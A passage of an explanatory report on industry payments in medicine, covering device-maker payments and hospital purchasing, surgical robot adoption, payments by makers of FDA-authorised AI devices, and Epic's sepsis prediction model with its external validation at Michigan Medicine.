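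Surgeons have a reasonable objection to such cuts. One told Gagliardi and colleagues that complications rise for a while when a contract forces surgeons to change implants, and that the cost of repeat operations then uses up the savings. He had no figures, but a surgeon who has fitted the same knee implant a thousand times probably fits it better than an unfamiliar one. This makes it hard for a hospital to tell whether a surgeon's preference comes from skill with the implant or friendship with the representative.

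Hospital contracts have reduced surgeons' freedom, and sellers have adapted. A medical assistant told O'Connor and colleagues that a representative often visited her practice to see both his own surgeon and a colleague who sat on the committee that decides what the hospital stocks. In another case, a company gave ear, nose and throat surgeons a free surgical tool. The surgeons tried it on perhaps 10 or 20 patients, thought the patients did well, and kept using it.

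### Payments matched to purchase orders

Bergman, Grennan and Swanson (2021), in *Lobbying Physicians*, matched Open Payments records to the purchase orders of 933 American hospitals from 2014 to 2017, in ten device categories including stents, implantable defibrillators, spinal screws, and artificial hips and knees. For each half-year, they calculated a company's average payment per relevant specialist at the hospital, such as orthopaedic surgeons for hips. They then checked whether the hospital bought from that company, and how much.

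In the average device category, 87% of sales went to hospitals where at least one relevant doctor had received a payment from a device company. At any given time, the average company had a payment relationship with a third of the hospitals, worth $392 per doctor per half-year.

Companies choose which surgeons to pay, just as they choose which prescribers to visit, so the size of the link between payments and hospital purchases depends heavily on the comparison used.

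| Comparison | Chance that the hospital buys from the company | Spending, where it does buy |
|---|---|---|
| Average payments against none, between companies at the same hospital | 24 points higher | 162% higher |
| Average payments against none, for the same company and hospital at different times | 5 points higher | 16% higher |
| After a large jump in payments, against before | 9.4 points higher | 27% higher |

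The first comparison includes every lasting reason for a hospital to favour a company. If its surgeons trained on one company's knee implants, they will use more of those implants and also see more of that company's representative. The second comparison removes these lasting preferences, but its estimate may be too small. Much of the change in payments from one half-year to the next is noise, such as a lunch that falls in July instead of June, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

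The third comparison, called an event study, looks only at large changes. Bergman and colleagues looked at cases where a company's payments at a hospital had been zero or in the bottom third of the range, then rose to the top third in the second half of 2015. The average rise was $438 per doctor. They compared purchases in the two years before and the two years after the rise with those at hospitals where payments stayed low. After the rise, the hospital spent 27% more on the paying company's devices, and the company's share of the hospital's purchases rose by 5.2 percentage points.

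This is suggestive, but the average category had only 28 hospitals with a jump. Purchases may also have begun to rise before the payments did. That early rise was statistically significant in some alternative analyses but not in the main one. Bergman and colleagues therefore warn against reading the result strictly as payments leading to purchases, since something else could have raised both. For example, if a hospital hires a surgeon who already prefers a company's implants, the company will sell more there and its representative will buy more lunches.

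Better evidence on whether the money changes surgeons' choices comes from a case where the government made companies cut payments. In 2007, under a settlement with the Department of Justice, the five companies that sold 95% of American hip and knee implants disclosed that they had paid 939 surgeons more than $198 million. The government then monitored the companies, and within a year both total payments and the number of surgeons paid had fallen by over 60%. Smieliauskas (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in Medical Technology Markets*, used hospital records from three states and found that surgeons who lost their payments moved 7 percentage points of their device use from their former sponsors to other companies. The change was concentrated among surgeons who could switch easily, as one would expect if the payments had kept them with their sponsors. Monitoring may have changed other parts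 of the sales relationship too, so the lost payments may not account for the whole shift, but it would be hard to explain if companies had merely paid surgeons who already preferred their devices.

### What the payments seem to buy

In the hospital data, payments from a device company were associated with that company having a larger share of the hospital's purchases, but not with the hospital buying more devices overall. So companies appear to be taking business from each other. The paying company's average price was about 4% higher in the loosest comparison and no higher in the comparison over time. Bergman and colleagues found no sign of unnecessary operations or inflated prices, the two kinds of waste people usually fear from such payments.

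This is partly reassuring. If all artificial knees are equally good, a patient loses nothing when a surgeon chooses one because its maker bought lunch. The price result also counts against the idea that representatives use payments to move surgeons to more expensive models, since that would raise the company's average price. But representatives on commission have a reason to push expensive parts whether or not they make payments, and a comparison of paid and unpaid hospitals would miss any overselling that happens at both.

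Bergman and colleagues also report that meals had a stronger link with purchases than training, consulting fees or royalties did. Where a company provided meals, they came to $27 per doctor per half-year, which is trivial to a cardiac surgeon, so a simple bribe is an unlikely explanation. If payments worked by educating surgeons, training would probably have the stronger link. Meals may instead create a sense of obligation, as in Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiment, or they may be a sign of something else, such as how often the company's representative is in the hospital.

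A dollar spent on meals seems to be associated with far more sales than a dollar spent on fees, but the effect of large fees is uncertain. In comparisons between companies at the same hospital, the paper's estimates imply that average meal spending and an average consulting payment of $617 were associated with almost the same gain in market share, roughly 70%. In the comparison over time, the gain was about 10% for meals, 5% for consulting and 1% for royalties. But few hospitals see large changes in consulting fees or royalties. In the average category, the event study had five hospitals with a jump in consulting and speaking fees and two with a jump in royalties. Smieliauskas studied mainly consulting payments and found that losing them mattered.

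Whether patients lose out depends on whether the payments move hospitals towards worse devices. Nobody has a reliable quality ranking for these products, so Bergman and colleagues used experts as a benchmark. They took teaching hospitals affiliated with the top 75 American medical schools, estimated what these would buy if their doctors received no payments, and measured how far other purchasing patterns were from that mix:

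*d* = √[Σ(*s* − *b*)²]

Here *s* is a company's share of a hospital's purchases, *b* is its share in the benchmark, and the sum covers the leading companies, up to four per category. A hospital that matched the benchmark except for moving 16% of its purchases from one company to another would score about 0.23.

Higher scores mean purchasing further from the benchmark, which is what unpaid top centres buy. Top centres with little or no payment scored 0.05, and those with high payments scored 0.23. Among other hospitals, the scores were 0.17 with low payments and 0.27 with high ones. The gap among top centres partly follows from the method, because any link between payments and market share will move paid top centres away from a benchmark based on unpaid ones. The gap among other hospitals is more informative. The highly paid ones were further from what the experts buy, whereas useful education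 would have moved them closer.

The test is valid only if unpaid experts choose best and their patients need the same devices as other patients. Bergman and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, patient mix and the intensity of care, which partly addresses the second assumption. They could not tell whether payments led hospitals to depart from the benchmark or companies targeted hospitals that would have departed from it anyway.

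They also had no data on how patients fared, but Annapureddy and colleagues did for implanted defibrillators. Patients tended to get a device from the company that had paid their doctor most, but Medical Xpress' *Manufacturer payments may influence device selection* (2020) reports no link between payments and complications in hospital. Paid doctors were also more likely to implant a more advanced type of defibrillator when the patient's condition called for it. The researchers did not follow patients after discharge, when harm from a worse device would be most likely to appear.

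Together, these studies make it likely that a company can influence what an institution buys by building relationships with the experts whose preferences the institution follows. A purchasing department may hold the price down without changing which company the institution buys from.

### Surgical robots

All ten of those categories were mature. A surgeon who needs a hip implant will use one from some company, so a company can gain sales only by taking them from a competitor. Payments for a new kind of product might persuade surgeons to use something they otherwise wouldn't. Surgical robots are the obvious example. Excluding royalties, they attracted about $97 million in payments from 2014 to 2017, more than any other device category, but Bergman and colleagues left them out because they compete with ordinary surgery across many operations.

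In *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons' Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, Loh, Norton and colleagues (2026) studied payments from Intuitive Surgical, which had nearly the whole market for robotic surgery. They used Medicare records for 20,313 surgeons who performed weight-loss surgery, gallbladder removals, bowel removals or abdominal wall hernia repairs between 2011 and 2021. The company paid 5,933 of them at least once.

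The paid surgeons received their first payments in different years, so Loh and colleagues used a staggered version of difference-in-differences. They aligned each paid surgeon's record to the year of the first payment and gave each unpaid surgeon a random year as a stand-in. They gave more weight to unpaid surgeons who resembled the paid ones, because the paid group differed from the unpaid group and was on average six years younger. The share of a surgeon's operations done with a robot rose from 0.8% before the first payment to 11.6% afterwards among paid surgeons, and from 0.6% to 1.4% among unpaid surgeons. The difference between the two changes, calculated from unrounded figures, is 9.9 percentage points. Other statistical models gave similar results, the lowest being 7.4 points.

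Surgeons who received larger payments had larger increases. Those who received $500 or less in total went from 1.5% to 3.7%, while those who received more than $10,000 went from 0.4% to 17.0%.

These operations are a good test of whether sales efforts can spread a product before the evidence supports it, because the case for using a robot in them is weak. Loh and colleagues cite research that found robotic gallbladder removal less safe than ordinary keyhole surgery, and robotic repair of abdominal-wall hernias less effective in the long run. For groin hernias, a randomised trial found similar results with and without a robot. Robots also cost more, yet robotic groin hernia repairs increased 40-fold.

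The evidence is better for some other operations. Noyes, Myneni and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in industry payments and volume and distribution of robot-assisted surgeries*, note that urological and gynaecological patients do better with robotic surgery than with open surgery. A surgeon who directs robotic surgery at the University of Utah told the American College of Surgeons that recent large trials show robotic surgery to be "just as good, if not better" than keyhole surgery. The review cited to support this claim covers cancer operations, which differ considerably from gallbladder removal.

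### The training defence

Device makers can defend their payments to doctors in a way that drug makers can't. A doctor can prescribe a new pill after reading the label, but a surgeon should practise with a robot before operating with it, and the manufacturer usually provides and pays for that training. According to the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, the agency makes sure that manufacturers run adequate training programmes for robotic devices. A surgeon who has already decided to use the robot therefore takes a course, and the course, flight and hotel appear in Open Payments. In that case, the payment coincides with the start of robotic surgery but didn't cause the surgeon's decision.

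Several of the results fit this explanation. Unpaid surgeons used a robot in only 1.4% of operations, as one would expect if almost everyone who starts using it goes through the company's training. The two groups also had similar trends before the first payment, which Loh and colleagues offer as support for their method. That check is usually valuable, but it is weak evidence here because surgeons who cannot use a robot until they have trained will have flat use before training and rising use after it, whatever made them sign up.

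Loh and colleagues reply that if payments only helped surgeons start using the robot, larger sums should not go with more robotic surgery. This is a fair point, and the surgeons who received the most were not heavy users to begin with. But the groups are based on each surgeon's total payments, including those made after robot use had risen. Companies often pay experienced users to teach and speak, so heavy use may have led to some of the large sums. A total of $500 or less would probably not cover a course with travel. Robot use among surgeons who received that amount rose by 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 among unpaid surgeons. If meals and other small payments have an effect of their own, it looks much smaller than 9.9 points.

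Noyes and colleagues found that robot makers paid physicians $186 million from 2015 to 2020, 73% of it for education and training and 26% for travel and food. This gives the defence some support, but the training category also includes grants and paid services other than consulting, so it may include fees to the surgeons who taught the courses.

Their data from New York State also show that robotic surgery can spread without a rise in payments to surgeons. Between 2015 and 2019, robotic operations rose by 75% in gynaecology and 17% in urology, while payments in those fields did not rise. In general surgery, robotic operations rose by 182% and payments by 150%, though the rise in payments could be due to chance. Noyes and colleagues suggest that companies pay most where the clinical case is weakest, since surgeons in the other two fields need less persuading. But the payments may also reflect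 training, because general surgeons were the newest users and had the most to learn.

A second rival explanation is that a hospital's decision to buy a robot leads to both the payments and the robot's use. For example, a hospital might buy a robot to keep up with a competitor and send ten surgeons on the company's course, and all ten would then receive a payment and start using the robot. This explanation has some support, because patients having urological or gynaecological surgery are two to five times more likely to have it done by robot where hospitals compete. Loh and colleagues adjusted for a hospital's size, region and teaching status, but this only partly deals with the problem, because they did not know which hospitals owned a robot or when they bought it. Comparing paid and unpaid surgeons at the same hospital, after the robot arrived, would be much more convincing.

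The 9.9 points are therefore best read as the combined effect of getting access to a robot, learning to use it and being courted by its maker. The effect of the payments alone is unknown, but probably much smaller. The figure also doesn't explain how the hospital came to buy the robot. Surgeons whom the company had courted may have asked the hospital to buy it, but neither Loh and colleagues nor Bergman and colleagues linked payments to robot purchases.

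The payments could still be harmful even if training explains most of the result. The residency director whom O'Connor and colleagues interviewed defended company courses and sent his trainees on them, but he also said, "If you go to a course by a vendor, it's a sales course." A surgeon who has spent a weekend learning one company's system has a good reason to prefer it afterwards, even without a gift. The FDA does not supervise or accredit physician training, so the seller has a large say in what physicians learn, including how much they hear about when not to use the product. Suppliers also led training in the NHS chest-scan programme.

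Surgeons told O'Connor and colleagues that they saw no alternative, because their hospitals and universities would not pay for courses. One former representative knew of an exception, a hospital that let no representatives into its operating rooms. It had trained its own staff on the hip and knee systems it used, and when something went wrong, the surgeons solved the problem themselves.

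## Payments from the makers of AI medical devices

Under American law, software that looks for disease in a chest scan is a medical device, so its maker usually has to report what it pays doctors. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and in 2025 two teams of researchers matched that list to Open Payments records from 2017 to 2023. The payments they found were small by the industry's standards but more than doubled over the period.

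### Two counts of the same payments

After a widely used set of cancer guidelines recommended an AI tool for prostate cancer, David-Dan Nguyen, a urology resident at the University of Toronto, searched Open Payments for money from the tool's maker. He found none, so he checked every AI device on the FDA's list (Palmer, *As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque*, 2025). He and his colleagues published the results as a research letter in JAMA. They found $59.1 million in research payments and $61.1 million in general payments, a total of $120.2 million, according to Psychiatric News' *Physician Payments by Companies With AI-Powered Medical Devices Increasing*.

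Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, counted $59.3 million to 46,315 clinicians. Their total is about half of Nguyen's because they left out research payments, which they put at roughly $60 million. (A third figure, the $179 million in AuntMinnie's *AI industry paid $39.7M for radiology devices between 2017 and 2023*, counts the research money twice.)

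The two figures for general payments differ by only 3%, although the teams counted different sets of payments. Nguyen's team included payments to teaching hospitals. Bergman, Patel and Shah counted only payments to clinicians, and only from companies whose payments nearly all concerned devices. They included every such payment from companies that sold only AI products, but for other companies they included only payments that named a product on the FDA's list. Matching company and product names across two databases is error-prone, and when they checked a tenth of the listed devices by hand, they found that their method had correctly captured 78% of the device matches and 89% of the payment value.

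Both teams found that general payments grew rapidly, from $6.6 million in 2017 to $13.3 million in 2023 in Nguyen's data and from $5.3 million to $14.5 million in the other study. AI's share of all device payments rose from 0.43% to 1.01%. Even so, seven years of payments for all the AI devices on the list came to about a third of what companies paid doctors in connection with one blood thinner, Xarelto, over a slightly longer period.

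Most of the growth seems to come from makers having more products to promote. AuntMinnie reports that the number of devices with any payments rose from 32 to 53. Dividing Nguyen's yearly totals by these numbers gives about $206,000 per device in 2017 and $251,000 in 2023, an increase of about a fifth. The wider reporting rules of 2021 also added 4,091 non-physician clinicians to the 2023 count. But the number of physicians who received payments rose too, from 7,911 to 14,066, so the rule change alone cannot explain the growth.

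### Who receives the money, and from whom

Bergman, Patel and Shah used Medicare's register of clinicians to sort the general payments by specialty. The percentages below are the shares of Medicare doctors who received at least one payment during the seven years.

| Specialty | Total for AI devices | Doctors paid for AI devices | Doctors paid for any device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery | $7.7 million | 30.9% | 88.6% |
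| Cardiac electrophysiology (heart rhythm) | $7.3 million | 74.9% | 90.2% |
| General cardiology | $6.6 million | 34.4% | 73.0% |
| Diagnostic radiology | $5.1 million | 7.6% | 44.4% |
| Orthopaedic surgery | $5.1 million | 5.9% | 84.2% |
| Neurology | $2.0 million | 6.2% | 55.7% |
| Interventional cardiology | $1.3 million | 48.6% | 86.5% |
| General surgery | $1.2 million | 2.1% | 76.2% |

The heart specialties together received about $15.6 million, more than any other field. Radiologists received surprisingly little, given that about three quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are for radiology. Nguyen's data, which include research payments, show the same imbalance, with nearly half of the money going to heart devices and about a third to radiology devices.

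Rita Redberg, a cardiologist who studies device safety, told Palmer that payments usually track how lucrative the market is. A doctor can often bill an insurer directly for a wearable or implanted heart monitor, while a hospital that buys software to read scans usually gets no extra payment for using it. A company that earns money each time a doctor orders its product has more reason to court individual doctors.

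The contact between device makers and clinicians looks similar to that in drug sales. Of the clinicians who received anything, 96.9% received food or drink, and the median payment to a general cardiologist was $21. A few doctors received far more. Only 1% of emergency medicine doctors received a payment, but the average payment was $2,298. The mix of meals, fees and travel was close to that for devices in general.

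Ten companies accounted for about 64% of the money. Biosense Webster, a Johnson & Johnson company that makes equipment for treating irregular heartbeats, made 82.5% of the payments to electrophysiologists. Ceribell, which sells a portable brain-wave monitor, made 69.1% of the payments to neurologists. These are shares of payments, not sales, so they do not prove that either company dominates its market.

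Three mainly hardware companies, Biosense Webster, Medtronic and the spinal implant maker NuVasive, accounted for a third of the total. The FDA's list includes equipment with some AI inside it as well as pure software, and a representative who buys a heart specialist lunch to discuss a mapping system would probably have done so even if the system contained no AI. Much of the total may therefore reflect ordinary device selling, so these payments are weaker evidence of how start-ups sell software to hospitals.

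Payments also varied by type of hospital. Bergman, Patel and Shah estimated the chance that a hospital had at least one affiliated doctor who had received an AI-device payment. Hospitals with 400 beds or more were 76% more likely to have such a doctor than hospitals with fewer than 100. Teaching hospitals were 34% more likely than others, and hospitals outside rural areas were 31% more likely than rural ones. Government-owned and for-profit hospitals were each 27% less likely than non-profits. Local household income had no clear association with whether a hospital had such a doctor.

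The link between hospital size and payments partly reflects how many doctors a hospital employs. Even if representatives chose doctors at random, a hospital with a thousand doctors would be more likely than one with twenty to employ someone who accepted a meal. The model adjusted for the number of beds but apparently not for the number of doctors, so it may also overstate the teaching-hospital effect.

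If companies do favour teaching hospitals, they are spending their money where buyers are best able to test a product for themselves. But doctors at these hospitals also lead professional societies and train younger colleagues, so a company that wins them over may reach smaller hospitals without visiting them.

### What FDA clearance shows

The FDA has not checked whether most AI medical devices help patients, though a doctor who hears about one over lunch may assume it has. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, of which 1,376 (96.2%) went through the 510(k) route.

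To show substantial equivalence, the maker compares its device with an older one, called the predicate, in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The maker does not have to run a clinical trial. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older device, so a long chain of devices can rest on very little clinical evidence. Bergman, Patel and Shah note that the predicates for AI devices often contain no AI and were meant for different tasks.

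Two other routes require more of makers. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which accounted for 37 of the authorisations. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which accounted for only 17 and requires the maker to supply clinical evidence. Makers normally need a new submission for significant changes to a device, but since 2022 they have been able to get a plan for future updates cleared in advance.

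There is a reasonable case for the lighter route. Many of these products sharpen an image or measure an organ, and it would be odd to require a trial that counts deaths before hospitals could use them. The FDA has also resisted loosening review further. In April 2026 it refused to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The list of FDA-approved AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, none of them using generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

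The number of devices with clinical evidence depends on what counts as evidence. The most generous measure is whether the public record mentions any study of the device's clinical performance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Of these, 505 (56%) had such a study, 218 had none, and 180 had missing information. Few of the studies were strong. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language of medical AI, 8% were prospective and 2% were randomised.

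A radiologist normally looks at the software's output and then decides, so testing the software alone leaves out that decision. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the public summaries for 717 radiology devices and found that 56 (8%) had been tested with a human in the loop.

Registered trials are the strictest measure. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered trial and found published papers for 12. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had trials, as did 12 of the 126 heart devices. These counts are minimums, and without a comparison group of non-AI devices, they cannot show that AI devices are less well tested.

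Ren and colleagues examined whether the missing evidence matters by comparing recalls. In the FDA's records, 2.6% of devices with a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. Much of that gap seems to reflect other differences between the devices, such as whether they included hardware. After adjustment for such differences, a typical radiology device had an estimated 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. Recalls are also a crude measure, because software that does no good may never be recalled.

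Across specialties, the AI figures do not fit the pattern that Noyes and colleagues suggested for surgical robots, in which companies spend most on doctors where the evidence is weakest. Heart devices attract the most money and also have a far higher rate of registered trials than radiology devices. Perhaps companies invest in both trials and payments to doctors where insurers will pay for the product. The pattern could still hold within a specialty, but nobody has compared payments with evidence product by product.

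Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers who counted the trials, called clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end" in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. He suggested that buyers ask the vendor for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and ask whether its patients resembled their own and which patients it excluded.

### Whether payments lead to purchases

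The two studies of AI payments measured what companies paid but had no data on which hospitals bought the devices or which doctors used them, so neither links payments to adoption. Shah told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that the effect of these relationships on clinical use is unknown and that he hopes to study it. Large teaching hospitals report using more AI, and their doctors receive more payments, but the hospitals' size and wealth could explain both.

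The payments might influence purchases, as payments from the makers of stents and artificial hips appear to. To test this, researchers would first need to know when each hospital started using each product. Purchase orders show this for an implant, but a hospital may buy software by subscription or as part of a contract for a scanner. Insurance claims record use only if the product has a billing code. Few do, and insurers actively pay for very few of the authorised AI devices, as Palmer reported in *Who will pay for AI in health care?* (2026). Researchers could most easily start with a heart product such as HeartFlow's, which calculates blood flow from a scan and which doctors can bill for separately. HeartFlow also made $2.6 million in payments. For most other products, researchers would need hospitals' contracts or vendors' records of when each site started using the product.

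They would then add up each company's payments to each hospital's doctors by quarter, separating payments made before the contract from those made after it, because a purchase can itself lead to payments for training, as with surgical robots. The basic analysis would use difference-in-differences to test whether a hospital becomes more likely to adopt a product after its maker starts paying the doctors there, relative to similar hospitals where the maker has not started.

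Doctors may still have become interested in the product before they met the representative. A stronger version of the study would therefore use changes unrelated to the hospital's interest, such as a company redrawing its sales territories or a nearby teaching hospital banning representatives. The researchers should also sort the products by quality of evidence. If payments increased adoption mainly of products that had passed external validation, companies might well be spreading useful information. It would be much more worrying if payments increased adoption of untested products just as much.

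A study of how these payments affect purchasing would have little data. Only 53 devices had payments in 2023, and a hospital may decide on a product only once in several years, whereas a doctor writes thousands of prescriptions. A study of a single product could easily miss an effect of the size found for established devices.

### What Open Payments leaves out

Most of the devices on the FDA's list do not appear in the payment data. Nguyen's team linked payments to 79 of 846 devices, and Bergman, Patel and Shah found 95 of 390 companies in the data. The two teams disagree about why the rest are missing. Nguyen told Palmer that a large majority of the missing makers probably had financial relationships with doctors but did not have to report them. Bergman, Patel and Shah think most of the missing companies paid nobody, because a company that seeks FDA authorisation for a device is covered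 by the reporting law.

The law covers a device only if Medicare or a similar public programme can pay for it and it needs FDA approval or notification before sale. Genevieve Kanter, one of Nguyen's co-authors, suggested that radiology software may fall outside the law because hospitals receive one bundled payment for reading a scan, with no separate amount for the software. But the regulation, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations, expressly includes devices paid for "as part of a bundled payment". Companies may still misread or ignore the rule.

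The structure of the industry also gives some support to Bergman, Patel and Shah. Golshani and Joseph found that 502 of 740 manufacturers had a single authorisation, and a start-up with one product may well lack a sales force to buy lunches. Each explanation is probably true of some companies. Researchers could test them by checking journal articles for doctors' declared ties to the missing companies.

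Much medical AI is not legally a medical device. A 2016 law excludes software for administration, electronic patient records and general wellness, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves. AI scribes, which write a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient, do not go through FDA review, so their makers have no payments to report for them. The prostate cancer tool that first made Nguyen curious also had no FDA authorisation at the time, so his search could find no payments even if its maker had made some.

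STAT (2026) reported on referral arrangements at Commure, a company that sells AI tools to clinics. According to internal documents, some payments depended on convincing peers to buy Commure's products, and one arrangement involved as much as $66,000. Such programmes are common in health technology, but they can break a federal law against kickbacks when public insurance pays for the product.

For many AI purchases, Open Payments also leaves out the people who make the decision. Kanter pointed out that hospitals often decide through a technology assessment committee, and companies do not have to report what they give to administrators who sit on one. A consulting fee from a vendor to a chief information officer could therefore go unreported. A payment to a community hospital for adopting a product could also go unreported, because teaching hospitals are the only hospitals that count as recipients.

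Hospitals' ownership stakes in vendors are also missing from the data. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires companies to report only stakes held by physicians and their immediate families. A hospital that owns shares in a vendor and also buys its software does not have its stake reported, even though it profits when other hospitals buy the software too. The $59.3 million also excludes physicians' own stakes.

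The Sunshine Act does not apply outside medicine, for example when a company flies a school superintendent to a conference or hires a retired police chief as a consultant. Local ethics rules may forbid some of this, but no national database records it, so anyone studying these sales has to piece the payments together from contracts, emails and court files.

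## The Epic sepsis model: an algorithm supplied with the records system

A company that supplies a hospital's patient records software can add an algorithm to the system staff already use, and the hospital may never compare the algorithm with a rival or sign a new contract. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of records software to American hospitals, spread a sepsis prediction tool to hundreds of them this way before anyone outside the company had tested it properly.

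Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that linked each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want an early warning.

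### How the model reached hospitals

Epic built the first version of the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a fairly simple formula that gives fixed weights to items in the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medications, and adds them up to produce a risk score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

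Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, date the model's release to 2018. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* later counted 170 hospitals and other care providers that had adopted it. The model did not need FDA review first, and no central body collected reports of its failures.

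Epic's customers could skip most of the bidding and integration work that slowed the NHS's chest-scan programme. The model already had access to the records it needed, and its alerts appeared in software that staff already used. Epic doesn't charge for the model, so hospitals had no purchase to submit to a committee. Hospitals also have little obvious reason to distrust Epic's sepsis score when they already trust its software with every prescription.

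Leaving Epic is hard because a hospital that changes its records system has to move every patient's file and retrain almost all of its staff. Few large hospital groups try. TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* reports that only two health systems with more than ten hospitals chose an organisation-wide records system in 2025, and both chose Epic, though policy uncertainty also discouraged such projects that year. Epic held 43.7% of the acute care hospital market, about twice its nearest rival's share. A hospital can switch off a bad alert without leaving Epic, and STAT reports that some did, but Epic can still offer its next algorithm to hospitals that remain customers.

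A start-up with a better model has to overcome these obstacles. In *Damn it, they're good*, the physician Robert Wachter describes a contest between AI start-ups and the records vendors, in which a built-in tool may win by being "good enough".

Surveys suggest that hospitals get much of their AI from their records vendors. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, 80% of the hospitals using it had models from their records vendor, and half had models they built themselves. Adoption was 90% among customers of the leading records vendor, presumably Epic, and 50% among other hospitals. Some of that gap probably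 reflects the size and wealth of the leading vendor's customers, since 86% of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones.

### Paying hospitals to adopt

In July 2021, STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems as much as $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic made the payments through an "honor roll" it had started in 2017. Hospitals that began using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Employees of several health systems told STAT that the sepsis tool routinely failed to spot the condition in advance and often raised false alarms. Some hospitals saw benefits after refining it, which took at least a year.

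Glenn Cohen, who directs Harvard's centre for health law, objected that Epic boasted about adoption rates it might be paying for. He also pointed out that Epic had not published its criteria or explained how it calculated the payments.

Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that it required hospitals to have a sepsis prediction model because sepsis is the leading cause of death in hospitals. A hospital could qualify with Epic's model, another vendor's or one it had built itself.

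That rule is better than paying only for Epic's own algorithm. But a hospital that wanted the grant could switch on Epic's model, which it already had for free, or buy a rival's and connect it, so most would presumably choose Epic's. Epic also described the requirement as having a model, and did not mention any standard for how well the model had to work.

These grants go to the institution, so they are more like a discount than a doctor's free lunch. Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, in which gifts influenced people spending someone else's money, therefore may not apply. A discount can still lead a hospital to adopt a tool before checking that it works, and nurses and patients bear the consequences of a bad alert. Nobody seems to have measured how many hospitals adopted the model because of the money, and Open Payments would not show this because its reporting rules apply to products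 that need FDA review.

Epic has continued the programme. It named 64 health systems to its honor roll in 2025, and NYC Health + Hospitals received $748,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* (2025). In 2026 a Louisiana system received $755,000 and one in Philadelphia received $418,000. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026) lists broad criteria, such as infrastructure and "staying current", that do not name any algorithm.

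Epic's position may also discourage hospitals from publishing unfavorable findings about its algorithms. Researchers at customer hospitals can study the algorithms but can't disclose proprietary details, and they may worry about damaging their employer's relationship with the company, according to *Health record company pays hospitals* (2021), a summary of STAT's reporting.

### The Michigan test

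Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, was already using the model when its researchers tested it. Their external validation, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021, covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. The researchers identified these cases from both diagnostic codes and clinical signs, such as failing organs, then checked what the model had predicted.

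The area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic's own tests had put it between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure describes how well a model ranks patients. Take one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, both at random, and compare their scores:

area under the curve = P(the patient with sepsis has the higher score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

The area under the curve is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of patients without sepsis wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. *Health record company pays hospitals* misreads the model's score of 0.63 when it describes the algorithm as right 63% of the time. A model can be fairly good at ranking patients with sepsis above patients without it and still be wrong in most of its alerts, because patients without sepsis far outnumber patients with it.

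The alerts themselves did badly. At Michigan's threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. The share of correct alerts follows from these figures:

2,552 − 1,709 = 843 cases caught

843 ÷ 6,971 = 0.12

About one alert in eight was correct, counting one alert per flagged hospitalisation. The other 6,128 were false alarms. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all hospitalisations, so an alert less than doubled the probability that a patient had it.

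Staff also learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It produced 6,971 alerts in total, or about 38 for each patient whom a prompt response might have helped.

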